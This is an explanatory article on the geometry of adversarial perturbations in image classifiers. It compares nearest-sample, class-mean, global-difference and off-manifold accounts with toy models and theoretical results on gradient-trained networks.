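# Do the nearest target-class images or the overall geometry of the classes set the direction of adversarial perturbations?

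## The question and the rival answers

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The input is usually a photograph and the classifier a neural network. Each pixel changes too little for a person to notice, but a network that labelled the picture "cat" now labels it "guacamole". Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, credit two research groups, one around Christian Szegedy and one around Battista Biggio, with demonstrating this independently in 2013. Szegedy's group also found that a perturbation made for one network often fools another with a different architecture or different training images. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) treats this as evidence of a systematic weakness, since a fault in one implementation would not transfer to others. Salvatore, Fort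 and Ganguli (2026) write in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that, after a decade of work, networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision and the geometric reasons remain mysterious.

The direction of an adversarial perturbation is harder to explain than its length. A random change of the same length usually doesn't change the network's label, so something about the network, and ultimately its training data, must determine which directions work. One old answer is that these directions point toward the nearest training images of the wrong class. Other explanations are based on the average image of each class, overall differences between the classes, or directions in which natural images hardly vary.

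### Images as points, classes as regions

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. An image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 grey values, or 784 numbers. An image from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. An ImageNet photograph at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Each list gives the coordinates of one point in pixel space, which has one dimension for each number in the list. A change to the image is an arrow from one point to another.

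Researchers measure the size of a perturbation either by its largest shift in any single value (the $L_\infty$ norm) or by its Euclidean length (the $L_2$ norm), the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. A perturbation that is small by the first measure can be large by the second. A common limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 per value on a scale from 0 to 1, a shift people often cannot see. If all 3,072 values in an image shift by that much, the Euclidean length is $\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}$, or about 1.7. The same shift in every value of an ImageNet picture gives a length of about 12.

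A network computes one score per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define the decision boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ as the set of inputs where the two scores tie:

$$B_{ij} = \{x : f_i(x) = f_j(x)\}$$

In an $n$-dimensional space, the decision boundary between two classes is a surface of $n-1$ dimensions, and it is generally curved. The shortest adversarial perturbation runs from the image to the nearest point on such a boundary and extends just far enough to cross it. Explaining the adversarial direction therefore means explaining why the boundary is closest to the image in that direction.

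The region that a network assigns to a class can include much more than real images of that class. Salvatore and colleagues explored the regions of a CIFAR-10 network by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network gave the chosen class more than 90% probability. The points they reached varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, whereas real images of one class vary in only about 10 or 20, depending on the estimate. Each search began from fresh noise, so some of the variation among the points they reached presumably comes from where the searches started, but the searches still reached the chosen class's region. Moving toward the "cat" region can therefore be quite different from moving toward photographs of cats, and the rival accounts disagree about how different.

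### How an attack finds its direction

Random search is a poor way to find adversarial perturbations. On two-class problems such as cat against aeroplane, *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) reports that random changes had to be significantly larger than adversarial ones to flip the label. In *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, a 2016 guest lecture at Berkeley, Goodfellow made the same point with three perturbations, each of Euclidean length 3.96. One moved the image into a different true class, a random one left its class unchanged, and one produced an input in what his slide labelled a "rubbish class".

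In a linear classifier, each class $i$ has a weight vector $w_i$, and its score is the dot product of $w_i$ with the image (multiply matching entries, then add). The shortest perturbation from class $\ell$ into class $j$ runs along $w_j - w_\ell$, and its length is the gap between the two scores divided by $\|w_j - w_\ell\|$. The easiest target is the class with the smallest ratio, as *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) proves. The direction to a given target is the same for every image of class $\ell$, but the length and the easiest target depend on the image's position.

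Deep networks have no such fixed vector, so attackers use the gradient of the loss, the error score that training reduces. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises with each pixel value, and close to one image it does the job that $w_j - w_\ell$ does everywhere in a linear model. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and two co-authors published in 2014, takes a single step: it shifts every pixel value by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) describes as a standard method, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

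$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right)$$

Here $y$ is the correct class, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ pulls the result back whenever the total change exceeds the permitted limit. With a Euclidean limit, attackers usually replace the sign of the gradient with the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with a chosen wrong class and takes steps that lower the loss.

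PGD needs the network and one image, so the training set can affect its result only through the trained weights. If PGD directions line up with the directions from that image to nearby training images, then training must have shaped the boundary that way. The training method in *Tensor Normalization and Full Distribution Training* (2021) uses an image of another class instead of computing a gradient. Its justification, that such an image already supplies a gradient toward that class, assumes much of what is in dispute.

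Speaking of a single adversarial direction is also a simplification. For 100 CIFAR-10 test images, Paiton and colleagues found the direction in which the decision boundary is nearest, then the nearest among all directions perpendicular to it, and so on up to 50 dimensions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly along this sequence. Each image therefore has many directions in which a small perturbation changes the classification, and an account that predicts one direction per image can explain at most the one in which the boundary is nearest.

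### Four candidate directions

All the candidate answers below assume a target class, the wrong class into which the perturbation moves the input. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) tested the same images at several resolutions and found that a targeted attack, which chooses this class in advance, needs only modestly more distortion than an attack that accepts any wrong class, and that the gap shrinks as the number of pixels grows.

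Let $x$ be an image of class $s$, and let $z_1, z_2, \dots$ be the training images of the target class $t$ in order of distance from $x$. Let $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$ be the class means, the averages of all training images in each class.

- From the image to its nearest target-class sample: $z_1 - x$.
- From the image to a local average, meaning an average of its $k$ nearest target-class samples: $\sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i z_i - x$, with non-negative weights $a_i$ that add up to 1.
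- From the image to the target class mean: $\mu_t - x$.
- From one class mean to the other: $\mu_t - \mu_s$.

In the nearest-sample account, the adversarial direction follows $z_1 - x$, from the image $x$ to its nearest target-class image $z_1$, or points from $x$ to the average of its $k$ nearest target-class images. In the class-mean account, it follows $\mu_t - \mu_s$, from the source-class mean to the target-class mean. With equal weights, the local average equals $\mu_t$ when $k$ includes the whole class, which is probably why the literature uses "centroid" for both. But a result about ten neighbours need not hold for five thousand images.

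The two arrows that involve the target class mean are also easy to mix up. They differ by a term that belongs to the individual image:

$$\mu_t - x = (\mu_t - \mu_s) + (\mu_s - x)$$

The last bracket is the negative of the image's deviation from its own class mean, which includes details such as the pose of this particular cat or the colour of this particular sofa. It averages to zero over the class, but for a single image it can outweigh the rest. Suppose the class means lie 1 unit apart and the image lies 3 units from its own class mean, in a direction perpendicular to the line between the means. We can compare directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and -1 if they are opposite. The cosine between $\mu_t - x$ and $\mu_t - \mu_s$ is $1/\sqrt{10}$, about 0.32. Now take a second image at the same distance from the class mean, whose deviation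 is perpendicular both to the first image's deviation and to the line between the means. The directions from the two images to the target mean have a cosine of 0.1, while the direction from the source mean to the target mean is the same for both images.

Any measured cosine should be compared with the value expected by chance. Two random directions in $n$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size, which is 0.036 for MNIST, 0.018 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0026 for ImageNet. A cosine of 0.2 on CIFAR-10 is therefore about eleven times the chance level, which suggests that neighbours have some influence, but 96% of the perturbation's squared length still lies in other directions.

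### Where the nearest-sample account comes from

The nearest-sample account is poorly documented. BenShmuel (2022), in *Meet You Halfway*, calls it the "centroid" approach, concedes that it is "not officially defined", and describes it as a weighted direction toward the closest samples from the target class. BenShmuel attributes it to a lecture Ian Goodfellow gave at Stanford in 2017 (at 1:11:54 in the recording). Shamir and colleagues cite the same moment in the lecture for the idea that adversarial examples move toward "some kind of centroid" of the nearest training images with the opposite label. The two attributions are not independent, since both papers come from the Weizmann Institute and BenShmuel is an author of both. Both papers bring up the account in order to reject it.

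The wording relies on those two papers. Neither the slides of the Stanford lecture, Goodfellow (2017), *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, nor the 2016 Berkeley slides contain a statement about nearest training images. A set of student notes in Chinese, *Lecture 16*, stops at 64:40, seven minutes before the remark. Chadha (2020), *What are adversarial examples?*, covers the same material through to the conclusion but does not include the remark.

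The notes record findings that fit poorly with the nearest-sample account. Researchers first suspected overfitting, which should make each network err in its own haphazard way, but different networks made the same mistakes. According to *Lecture 16*, the offset between a clean image and its adversarial version also fooled the network when researchers added it to other clean images. Goodfellow took this as a sign that the effect was systematic and attributed it to networks responding too linearly to their inputs. An offset that works on many images is unlikely to point to the nearest neighbours of each one. Whatever Goodfellow meant at 1:11:54, the nearest-sample account is better regarded as a widespread mental picture than as Goodfellow's theory.

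The nearest-image account is intuitive because it holds in a simple drawing. If a curve separates two clusters of dots of different colours and lies as far from both as possible, the shortest path from a dot across the curve leads toward the nearest dots of the other colour. BenShmuel accepts that the account may do well on elementary problems of this kind. The objection is that natural images lie very far from one another, so the drawing is misleading.

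### Two answers that leave the neighbours out

In BenShmuel's own global-difference account, all adversarial directions reflect a difference between the whole class distributions, and no individual training image determines them. Images close together may still have similar directions because the boundary behaves similarly throughout their region. The same difference may take another form elsewhere.

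Shamir and colleagues develop the off-manifold account as the dimpled manifold model. It starts from the observation that natural images lie on or near the image manifold, a thin, lower-dimensional region of pixel space. They argue that training places the decision boundary close to this manifold, so the shortest path across the boundary runs roughly perpendicular to the manifold and away from natural images of every class.

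### What each account predicts

These accounts differ in testable ways, most plainly in whether images share a perturbation direction. Under the nearest-sample account, two images should share a direction only if they have roughly the same target-class neighbours, whereas under the class-mean account, every image of a class has the same direction. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes one fixed vector that changes the label of most natural images, which is hard to explain if the direction depends on each image's own neighbours.

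Another check is to retrain the network without the nearest target-class images. If the nearest samples set the direction, the perturbation should swing toward whichever images are now nearest. The class mean, however, barely moves. Removing ten of the 5,000 images in a CIFAR-10 class shifts it by 0.2% of the distance between the mean and the average of those ten. Retraining from random weights changes a network somewhat even when the data stay the same, so the fair comparison is with a second network retrained on the full set.

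The appearance of perturbations is weaker evidence, but anyone can inspect it. A perturbation that moved a cat image toward a guacamole photograph should, when magnified, show guacamole with a faint cat subtracted. Most adversarial perturbations instead look like featureless noise. Shamir and colleagues explain that a random unit vector perpendicular to the guacamole direction spreads its length over all the other coordinates, each of size about $1/\sqrt{n}$.

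Under every account, the nearest target-class image $z_1$ limits the length of the shortest perturbation into that class. If the network labels $z_1$ correctly, the straight line from $x$ to $z_1$ must enter the target region somewhere, so the shortest perturbation cannot be longer than $\|z_1 - x\|$. The drawing with two clusters also implies that the boundary lies about halfway along this line. Paiton and colleagues have some evidence that the line does not cross the boundary at the point nearest to $x$. They found that the boundary is less curved where it separates two test images than where it separates an image from its adversarial version, which suggests that these are two different places.

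A very short perturbation is evidence against the halfway picture, but it does not distinguish between the other accounts. In the earlier example, the means are 1 unit apart and the images lie 3 units from their own means in mutually perpendicular directions. A flat boundary halfway between the means is 0.5 units from each image, while two images of opposite classes are about 4.4 units apart. The class-mean account is therefore compatible with perturbations about a ninth as long as the distance between images, even without an image manifold.

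The table lists the predictions. Neither BenShmuel nor Shamir and colleagues address every question in it, so some entries in the last two rows are inferences from their descriptions.

| Account | Do neighbouring images share a direction? | Does the direction change if the nearest target samples go and the network trains again? | Does the perturbation look like the target class? | Length compared with the distance to the nearest target-class image |
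|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-sample | Yes, if they have the same target-class neighbours; distant images of the class do not | Yes, toward the next-nearest samples | Yes, like a faint copy of particular images | About half, if the boundary runs midway |
| Class-mean | Yes, and so do all other images of the class | Hardly | Like a blurred average of the target class minus a blurred average of the source class | No fixed ratio; far below half if images scatter widely around their class means |
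| Global-difference | Usually, because the boundary behaves alike in one region | Hardly, if the remaining images still represent the class | Not necessarily; any property that separates the distributions will do | No fixed ratio |
| Off-manifold | Probably, where the manifold and the boundary keep the same orientation | Little, unless the boundary near the image changes shape | No, mostly like noise | A tiny fraction |

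## Toy problems in two dimensions and in thousands

On artificial data, we can specify the distribution of each class and calculate which direction reaches the decision boundary in the shortest distance. We can then compute the cosine between that direction and the direction to a neighbour or a class mean. The answer in 3,072 dimensions, the number in CIFAR-10, is very different from the answer in two dimensions, where a drawing makes the nearest-sample account look obvious.

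### Two round clouds

Suppose the two classes are round Gaussian clouds centered at $m$ and $-m$, where $m$ has length 2 and the standard deviation is 1 in every coordinate. The classifier with the fewest errors labels a point $x$ by the sign of $m \cdot x$. Its boundary is flat, perpendicular to $m$ and halfway between the means, and it mislabels 2.3% of points in any number of dimensions. For a point in the $+m$ class, the shortest path to the boundary is in the direction $-m$, and the boundary is on average 2 units away.

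We consider the vector from such a point, $x = m + \xi$, to a sample of the other class, $z = -m + \zeta$, where $\xi$ and $\zeta$ are the random deviations of the two points from their class means.

$$z - x = -2m + (\zeta - \xi)$$

The first part, $-2m$, has length 4 and points in the best direction. The rest is noise, and each of the $d$ coordinates adds about 2 to its squared length. The cosine between the arrow and the best direction is therefore typically

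$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{16 + 2d}}$$

This is 0.89 for $d = 2$ and 0.05 for $d = 3{,}072$. The classes are equally far apart in both cases, but for $d = 3{,}072$ the noise is about 78 units long. The arrow still crosses the boundary about halfway along, after 39 units, although 2 units in the best direction would be enough.

The nearest-sample account relies on the closest sample, not a typical one, but this makes little difference in high dimensions because distances concentrate. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) describes how the ratio of the nearest distance to the typical distance approaches 1. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between Gaussian points in 300 dimensions. Most are around 25 and none is below 20. A little noise is then likely to change which point is nearest,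 so two almost identical images can easily have different nearest neighbours. With 5,000 target samples in the 3,072-dimensional cloud problem, the nearest is about 75 units away, a typical one is 78 away, and the cosine is still 0.05.

Choosing the nearest sample even reduces alignment slightly. A sample is close to $x$ partly because it deviates from its class mean toward $x$, which shortens both the useful part of the arrow and the noise. The effect is easier to see in two dimensions, where the clouds overlap and the nearest of 5,000 samples can be very close to $x$. For a point at the centre of its cloud, the average cosine is then about 0.7, so the two-dimensional drawing supports the nearest-sample account only roughly.

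Averaging many neighbours removes their deviations but not the image's own deviation $\xi$, so even the arrow from the image to the exact target class mean has a cosine of only $4/\sqrt{16+d}$, or 0.07 for $d = 3{,}072$. The difference between the two class means does not contain $\xi$. If we estimate each mean from 5,000 images, sampling noise adds only $2d/5{,}000$, about 1.2, to a squared length of 16, and the cosine is 0.96.

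A cosine of 0.05 is almost three times the chance level of 0.018. Averaged over many images, it would look like a small but reliable tendency of perturbations to point toward the nearest samples. But the best boundary here depends only on the two distributions and would not move if any one sample were removed. A positive cosine with the nearest samples is therefore weak evidence that those samples set the direction.

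Neighbours can still be useful in other problems. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) argues that neighbourhood relations can remain accurate even when noise dominates the distances. But in the cloud problem, by a rough calculation, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point would be right only about 60% of the time, against 97.7% for the best boundary. How well such a classifier does on images depends on how much the images vary in directions unrelated to the class.

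### How many dimensions images have

Photographs don't fill all 3,072 dimensions. If the clouds varied in only 30, the first formula would give 0.46, and the nearest-sample account would look respectable again. (The nearest of 5,000 samples would do slightly worse than a typical one, at roughly 0.4.)

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of common image datasets, meaning the number of variables needed to describe how the images vary. Their method compares the distances from an image to its first few neighbours, which grow quickly from one neighbour to the next when the dimension is low and become nearly equal as it rises. The estimates were 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, depending on how many neighbours they used. As a check, they ran the method on dog pictures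 from an image generator with 10 free inputs, and the estimate settled around 10.

Other methods give much higher estimates. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) used a diffusion model, a generator that learns to remove noise from images, and estimated 97 dimensions for MNIST at full size and 30 after shrinking the images to 12 by 12 pixels. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports diffusion-based estimates of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and describes the neighbour-based figures as severe underestimates.

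The disagreement arises because, in high dimension, dimension estimates from neighbour distances tend to be too low and those from the angles between neighbours too high (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026, *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*). Differences in contrast between images can distort the estimates further. Huang, Chen and Chung imitated this with 70-dimensional artificial data whose samples differed in overall amplitude. A method that combines distances and angles estimated the dimension as 22.8, and a modified version estimated it as 66.7.

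The table shows what the round-cloud formulas give for some of these numbers.

| Dimensions | Source of the number | Cosine of the best direction with the arrow to a typical target sample | Cosine with the arrow to the target class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Flat drawing | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 13 | CIFAR-10, lowest estimate of Pope and colleagues | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 43 | ImageNet, highest estimate of Pope and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.52 |
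| 97 | MNIST, *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 152 | Digit 9, *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 3,072 | All pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image | 0.05 | 0.07 |

These cosines probably favor the nearest-sample account too much. The formula depends on the total spread of a class relative to the gap between the means, whereas intrinsic dimension counts the directions in which the data vary close to one image. The two can differ a lot, as with a tangled piece of string, which has one intrinsic dimension but spreads out in three. A curved 30-dimensional sheet of images can spread through hundreds of pixel directions, and the vector from one image to another then contains noise in all of them.

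Low dimension also makes the off-manifold account possible, because a classifier can classify its training images correctly and still react strongly to directions in which images hardly vary. The round clouds can't show this because they have the same spread in every direction.

### Clouds of unequal spread

Suppose the two clouds are in the plane, with means $m$ and $-m$, where $m = (1, 0.05)$. Each has variance 1 in the first coordinate and 0.0001 in the second. Each cloud is therefore a long, thin horizontal streak, and one lies above the other with a narrow gap between them.

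The best classifier weighs each coordinate by how reliable it is, so it divides by the variance. In general, its direction is $\Sigma^{-1}m$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records the spread of the data in every direction. Here

$$\Sigma^{-1} m = \left(\frac{1}{1}, \frac{0.05}{0.0001}\right) = (1, 500)$$

The adversarial direction is almost vertical, whereas the line between the class means is almost horizontal. The cosine between them is 0.05, as low as for the nearest-sample direction in 3,072 dimensions. The boundary passes 0.052 units from each class mean, although the means are 2.0 units apart. The literature calls it boundary tilting when a boundary leans toward a direction of small variance in this way.

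A classifier would have such a fragile boundary because it gives much higher accuracy. A classifier that used the direction between the means would mislabel 16% of points, while the best classifier mislabels fewer than one in a million. The classes differ by only 0.1 in the vertical direction, but that is ten standard deviations.

The nearest-sample account works very well in this plane. With 5,000 samples per streak, the nearest opposite sample lies almost straight across the gap, close to the best direction. But here too, the account fails in high dimension. If we add 3,070 coordinates with variance 1 and no difference between the classes, the nearest sample is again about 75 units away, and the gap of 0.1 has almost no effect on the direction to it. The best direction doesn't change, because the new coordinates carry no information about the class. It still depends on the means and the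 covariance together, which fits BenShmuel's global-difference account better than either simpler one.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) analysed the general case of this Gaussian model in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Two classes have means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and share a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the fitted classifier labels $x$ by the sign of $x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu$. The paper attributes adversarial vulnerability to a mismatch between the Euclidean distance that limits the attacker and the distance the classifier uses, which is relative to the spread of the data. For a fixed total variance, the extra loss that an attacker can cause is smallest when the spread is the same in all directions.

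The authors also worked out what happens under robust training, in which the classifier learns from inputs that an attacker has already perturbed. The estimated means stay the same, but the estimated covariance changes to

$$\Sigma_r = \frac{1}{2}\Sigma + \frac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\frac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \frac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which stands for equal spread in all directions, and $1/\lambda$ is close to zero for a weak attacker and grows as the attacker gets stronger. (The proof covers attackers up to a certain strength and a slightly relaxed version of the training problem.) The classifier then treats the thin direction as if it were thicker and relies on it less.

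For the two streaks, this formula gives a cosine between the classifier's direction and the line between the means of 0.26 when $1/\lambda = 0.01$ and 0.89 when $1/\lambda = 0.1$, up from 0.05. The distance from a class mean to the boundary grows from 0.052 to 0.26 and then to 0.89, but the error rate also grows, from almost zero to 11% and then 15%. Ilyas and colleagues prove more generally that the smallest cosine between the gradient and the line between the classes, taken over all possible means, is larger after robust training. In this model, the class-mean account therefore describes robust classifiers better than ordinary ones.

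### Two concentric spheres

The class-mean account predicts no direction for adversarial perturbations when the class means are equal, as they are in the problem studied in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*. One class is the surface of a sphere of radius 1, and the other is the surface of a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The main experiments use spheres in 500 dimensions.

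For a point $x$ on the inner sphere, the shortest way to the outer sphere is straight outward, but in 500 dimensions the arrow from $x$ to the nearest outer sample points inward. Two random directions in 500 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a typical outer sample $z$ has a component along $x$ close to 0, while $x$ itself is at 1. The arrow from $x$ to $z$ therefore has a cosine of about -0.61 to the outward direction. For the nearest of 5,000 outer samples, the cosine is about -0.52. The arrow points outward only if the sample lies beyond the tangent plane at $x$, and fewer than one outer sample in $10^{98}$ does. In two dimensions, 22% of the outer circle lies beyond the tangent line, so with a few dozen samples the arrow to the nearest one almost always points outward.

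For points on the outer sphere, however, the same account works fairly well. The best direction is inward, and its cosine with the direction to a typical inner sample is 0.79. The target class mean is the spheres' common centre, so the direction to it is the best one for outer points but the opposite of the best one for inner points.

Nearest-neighbour classification also fails here because distances concentrate. Two inner points are typically 1.41 apart, an inner and an outer point 1.64, and two outer points 1.84. The closest training point to almost any input is therefore an inner one, and a nearest-neighbour classifier would label nearly everything "inner". The distances still identify the spheres, because those within each sphere concentrate at the radius times $\sqrt{2}$. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) uses this property and argues that its method gives a nearly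 perfect classifier even against adversarial inputs. The training points as a group therefore carry plenty of information about the boundary, even though the nearest one alone carries almost none.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that returns to the sphere after every step, so that the true class of the input never changed. The attack still found errors, which on the inner sphere were an average of 0.18 from the starting point. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the two closest were 1.25 apart, so the errors were much closer to the starting point than any other sample was, even one of the same class.

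These errors lay along the sphere, in directions we would not expect from either the radial calculation or the neighbours. In a random two-dimensional slice through the centre, the network's boundary was almost a perfect circle between the two spheres. In a slice that contained an adversarial direction, the boundary was badly warped, and the network confidently classified some points more than 2 units from the centre as belonging to the inner sphere. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors, though some might have existed.

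A simpler network in the same paper makes the warping easier to understand. It squares its hidden activations, and its boundary is always an ellipsoid around the centre:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$$

The $z_i$ are the coordinates of the input along the ellipsoid's axes, and the $\alpha_i$ are numbers the network has learned. The network classifies every point correctly only if every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2$, about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, most of the 500 $\alpha_i$ were outside this range. The text gives the number as 325, and a figure caption gives it as 394. Yet the network misclassified none of 20 million random points, because a random point lies partly along every axis and the errors in the $\alpha_i$ average out. An attacker moves the point toward an axis whose $\alpha_i$ is outside the range, so the errors no longer average out. Training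 on 50 million points put every $\alpha_i$ in the right range.

The shortest perturbation therefore depends on which axes the network got wrong. These errors are a property of the whole boundary, and nothing in the setup ties them to the nearest outer samples. The global-difference account doesn't fit well either, because the spheres are perfectly symmetric and the two distributions favor no axis. The finite sample and the course of training must determine which axes the network gets wrong. In another run, the squaring network started from a perfect solution, and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 training steps, because the average loss can fall while the worst case gets worse.

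Gilmer and colleagues also proved that if any classifier on this data labels a share $p$ of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of order $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the dimension and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With 1% errors in 500 dimensions, this limit is about 0.10. In high dimension, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to any given equator, so even a small cap around one pole is close to most points. Networks of three designs came near the limit. The limit applies only to distance, so the errors can lie in any direction.

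The limit probably explains little about photographs. For MNIST, *Adversarial Spheres* constructs a set that contains 1% of the images but is on average 6.59 units from a random image. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7% and an average distance to the nearest error of only 1.3, so the geometry of the digits would allow errors about five times as far away. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also concludes that the sphere argument is probably not enough by itself to explain adversarial examples in practice.

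### What training does to clustered data

The direction $\Sigma^{-1}m$ is perpendicular to the boundary of the best classifier for two Gaussian classes, but gradient descent may reach a different boundary. A series of papers has proved which boundary it reaches for small two-layer networks on well-separated data. In these networks, each hidden neuron $j$ computes $w_j \cdot x + b_j$ and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise (a ReLU). The network's output is a weighted sum of these values, and its sign is the predicted class.

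Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, considered training examples $x_i$ that are nearly perpendicular to one another, with labels $y_i = \pm 1$. They relied on an earlier theorem about gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. By that theorem, once the network classifies all its training examples correctly, further training turns its weights toward a point that satisfies the first-order conditions of a margin problem, which is to make the weights as small as possible while keeping the output for each example at least 1 on the correct side. This point need not be the optimum, but every neuron's weight vector there is a weighted sum of training examples.

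The nearest-sample account might seem to have a chance here, since the boundary consists of training examples in a literal sense. But the authors proved that one perturbation works for all the examples:

$$z = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$$

with some positive number $\eta$. Subtracting $z$ flips every positive example, and adding it flips every negative one. If the classes have equal size, this sum is proportional to the difference between the two class means, so the class-mean account holds exactly for this perturbation. The theorem doesn't show that it is the shortest one for each example, only that it is short. For $m$ examples in $d$ dimensions its length is of order $\sqrt{d/m}$, while any two examples are about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart.

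The paper shows how this happens with a dataset that has one training example on each coordinate axis, at distance $\sqrt{d}$ from the origin, and half the examples in each class. One network has a neuron for each example, with a negative bias that keeps it inactive for all the others. A perturbation shorter than $\sqrt{d}/2$ can then affect only one neuron and can't flip the output. Another network has weights half as large and no biases. It does better on the margin problem because its weights are smaller, but every example sits exactly at the threshold of all the other neurons. A small step toward all the opposite-class examples at once activates half the neurons, and a step of length $2\sqrt{2}$ is enough to flip the output in any dimension.

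For $d = 3{,}072$, the perturbation is 2.8 units long, compared with 27.7 for the robust network and 78 for the distance to an opposite example. All opposite examples are equally far away, so there is no single nearest one. The cosine between the perturbation and the direction to any one of them is $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.018, which is the chance level.

The assumptions are strict. All inputs have length $\sqrt{d}$, each class contains at least a fixed share of the examples, and

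$$m \le \frac{d+1}{3(p+1)}$$

where $p$ is the largest inner product, in absolute value, between two different examples. With 3,072 dimensions and exactly perpendicular examples, this permits 1,024 of them. With random directions, it permits only about eight. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and since raw pixel values are never negative, most pairs have large inner products. An extension of the theorem allows any number of examples as long as those exactly on the margin meet the conditions, but then it guarantees only that those examples flip.

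The effect seems to extend further than the proof. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on up to $d^{1.5}$ random points (about 30,000 at most) in 100 to 1,000 dimensions. At least 92% of the points ended up on the margin (with 10% tolerance), and a single perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$ flipped all the points on the margin. Changing the network's width from 100 to 8,000 neurons barely changed the results. The labels were random, so the class means differed only by chance. The network's perturbations still followed the difference between the means, even though that difference held no information about new data.

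In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) extended the result to new test inputs. Their data form $k$ round clusters whose centres $\mu^{(j)}$ have length $\sqrt{d}$ and are nearly perpendicular, and all points in a cluster share a label $y^{(j)}$. The training set must contain at least $k \ln^2 d$ points, with a very large upper limit, and each class needs at least a fixed share of the clusters. Gradient flow then leads to a network that classifies new points well, but adding a multiple of $\sum_j y^{(j)}\mu^{(j)}$, with a length of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, changes the predicted label of almost all of them. There is a network that withstands any perturbation of length up to $\sqrt{d}/8$, but training doesn't produce it. The perturbation doesn't depend on the network's width or starting weights, so it would transfer between such networks.

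The paper compares the trained network with a nearest-neighbour classifier. When the clusters are tight, both label new points correctly. Fooling the nearest-neighbour classifier takes a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d}$, because the input has to move about halfway to another cluster. A much smaller perturbation fools the network. A classifier that follows the nearest samples would therefore be robust on this data, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial perturbations come from following them.

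The two directions differ more as the number of clusters grows. If there are $k$ tight, perpendicular clusters, half in each class, the cosine between the signed sum and the arrow from one centre to an opposite centre is $\sqrt{2/k}$. With two clusters the cosine is 1, so the directions coincide, as in the two-dimensional drawing. It falls to 0.45 with ten clusters and 0.045 with a thousand.

The formal conditions of Frei and colleagues are again far from image data. They include the term $4\sigma\sqrt{d}\ln d$, where $\sigma$ is the spread within a cluster and $d$ is the number of dimensions. With $\sigma = 1$ and 3,072 dimensions, this term is so large that the conditions don't allow even one cluster. With very tight clusters ($\sigma = 1/\sqrt{d}$) and perpendicular centres, they allow at most nine. Frei and colleagues didn't try to find the best constants, so the same behaviour may well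 occur outside these limits, but their proof doesn't cover it.

Gradient flow also reaches its final direction only after infinite time. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves that after a finite number of steps of ordinary gradient descent, each neuron for the positive class is close to a multiple of the average of all positive cluster centres, and the same holds for the negative class. A perturbation with length of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ along the difference between the two classes' sums of centres then reduces accuracy to almost zero. The proof assumes exactly perpendicular centres of equal length, classes with similar numbers of clusters, very small starting weights and a fixed second layer. It also requires $d$ to grow at least as fast as $k^{10}$. Taken literally, that condition rules out the paper's experiment with 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions by a wide margin, but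 the experiment still showed the averaging.

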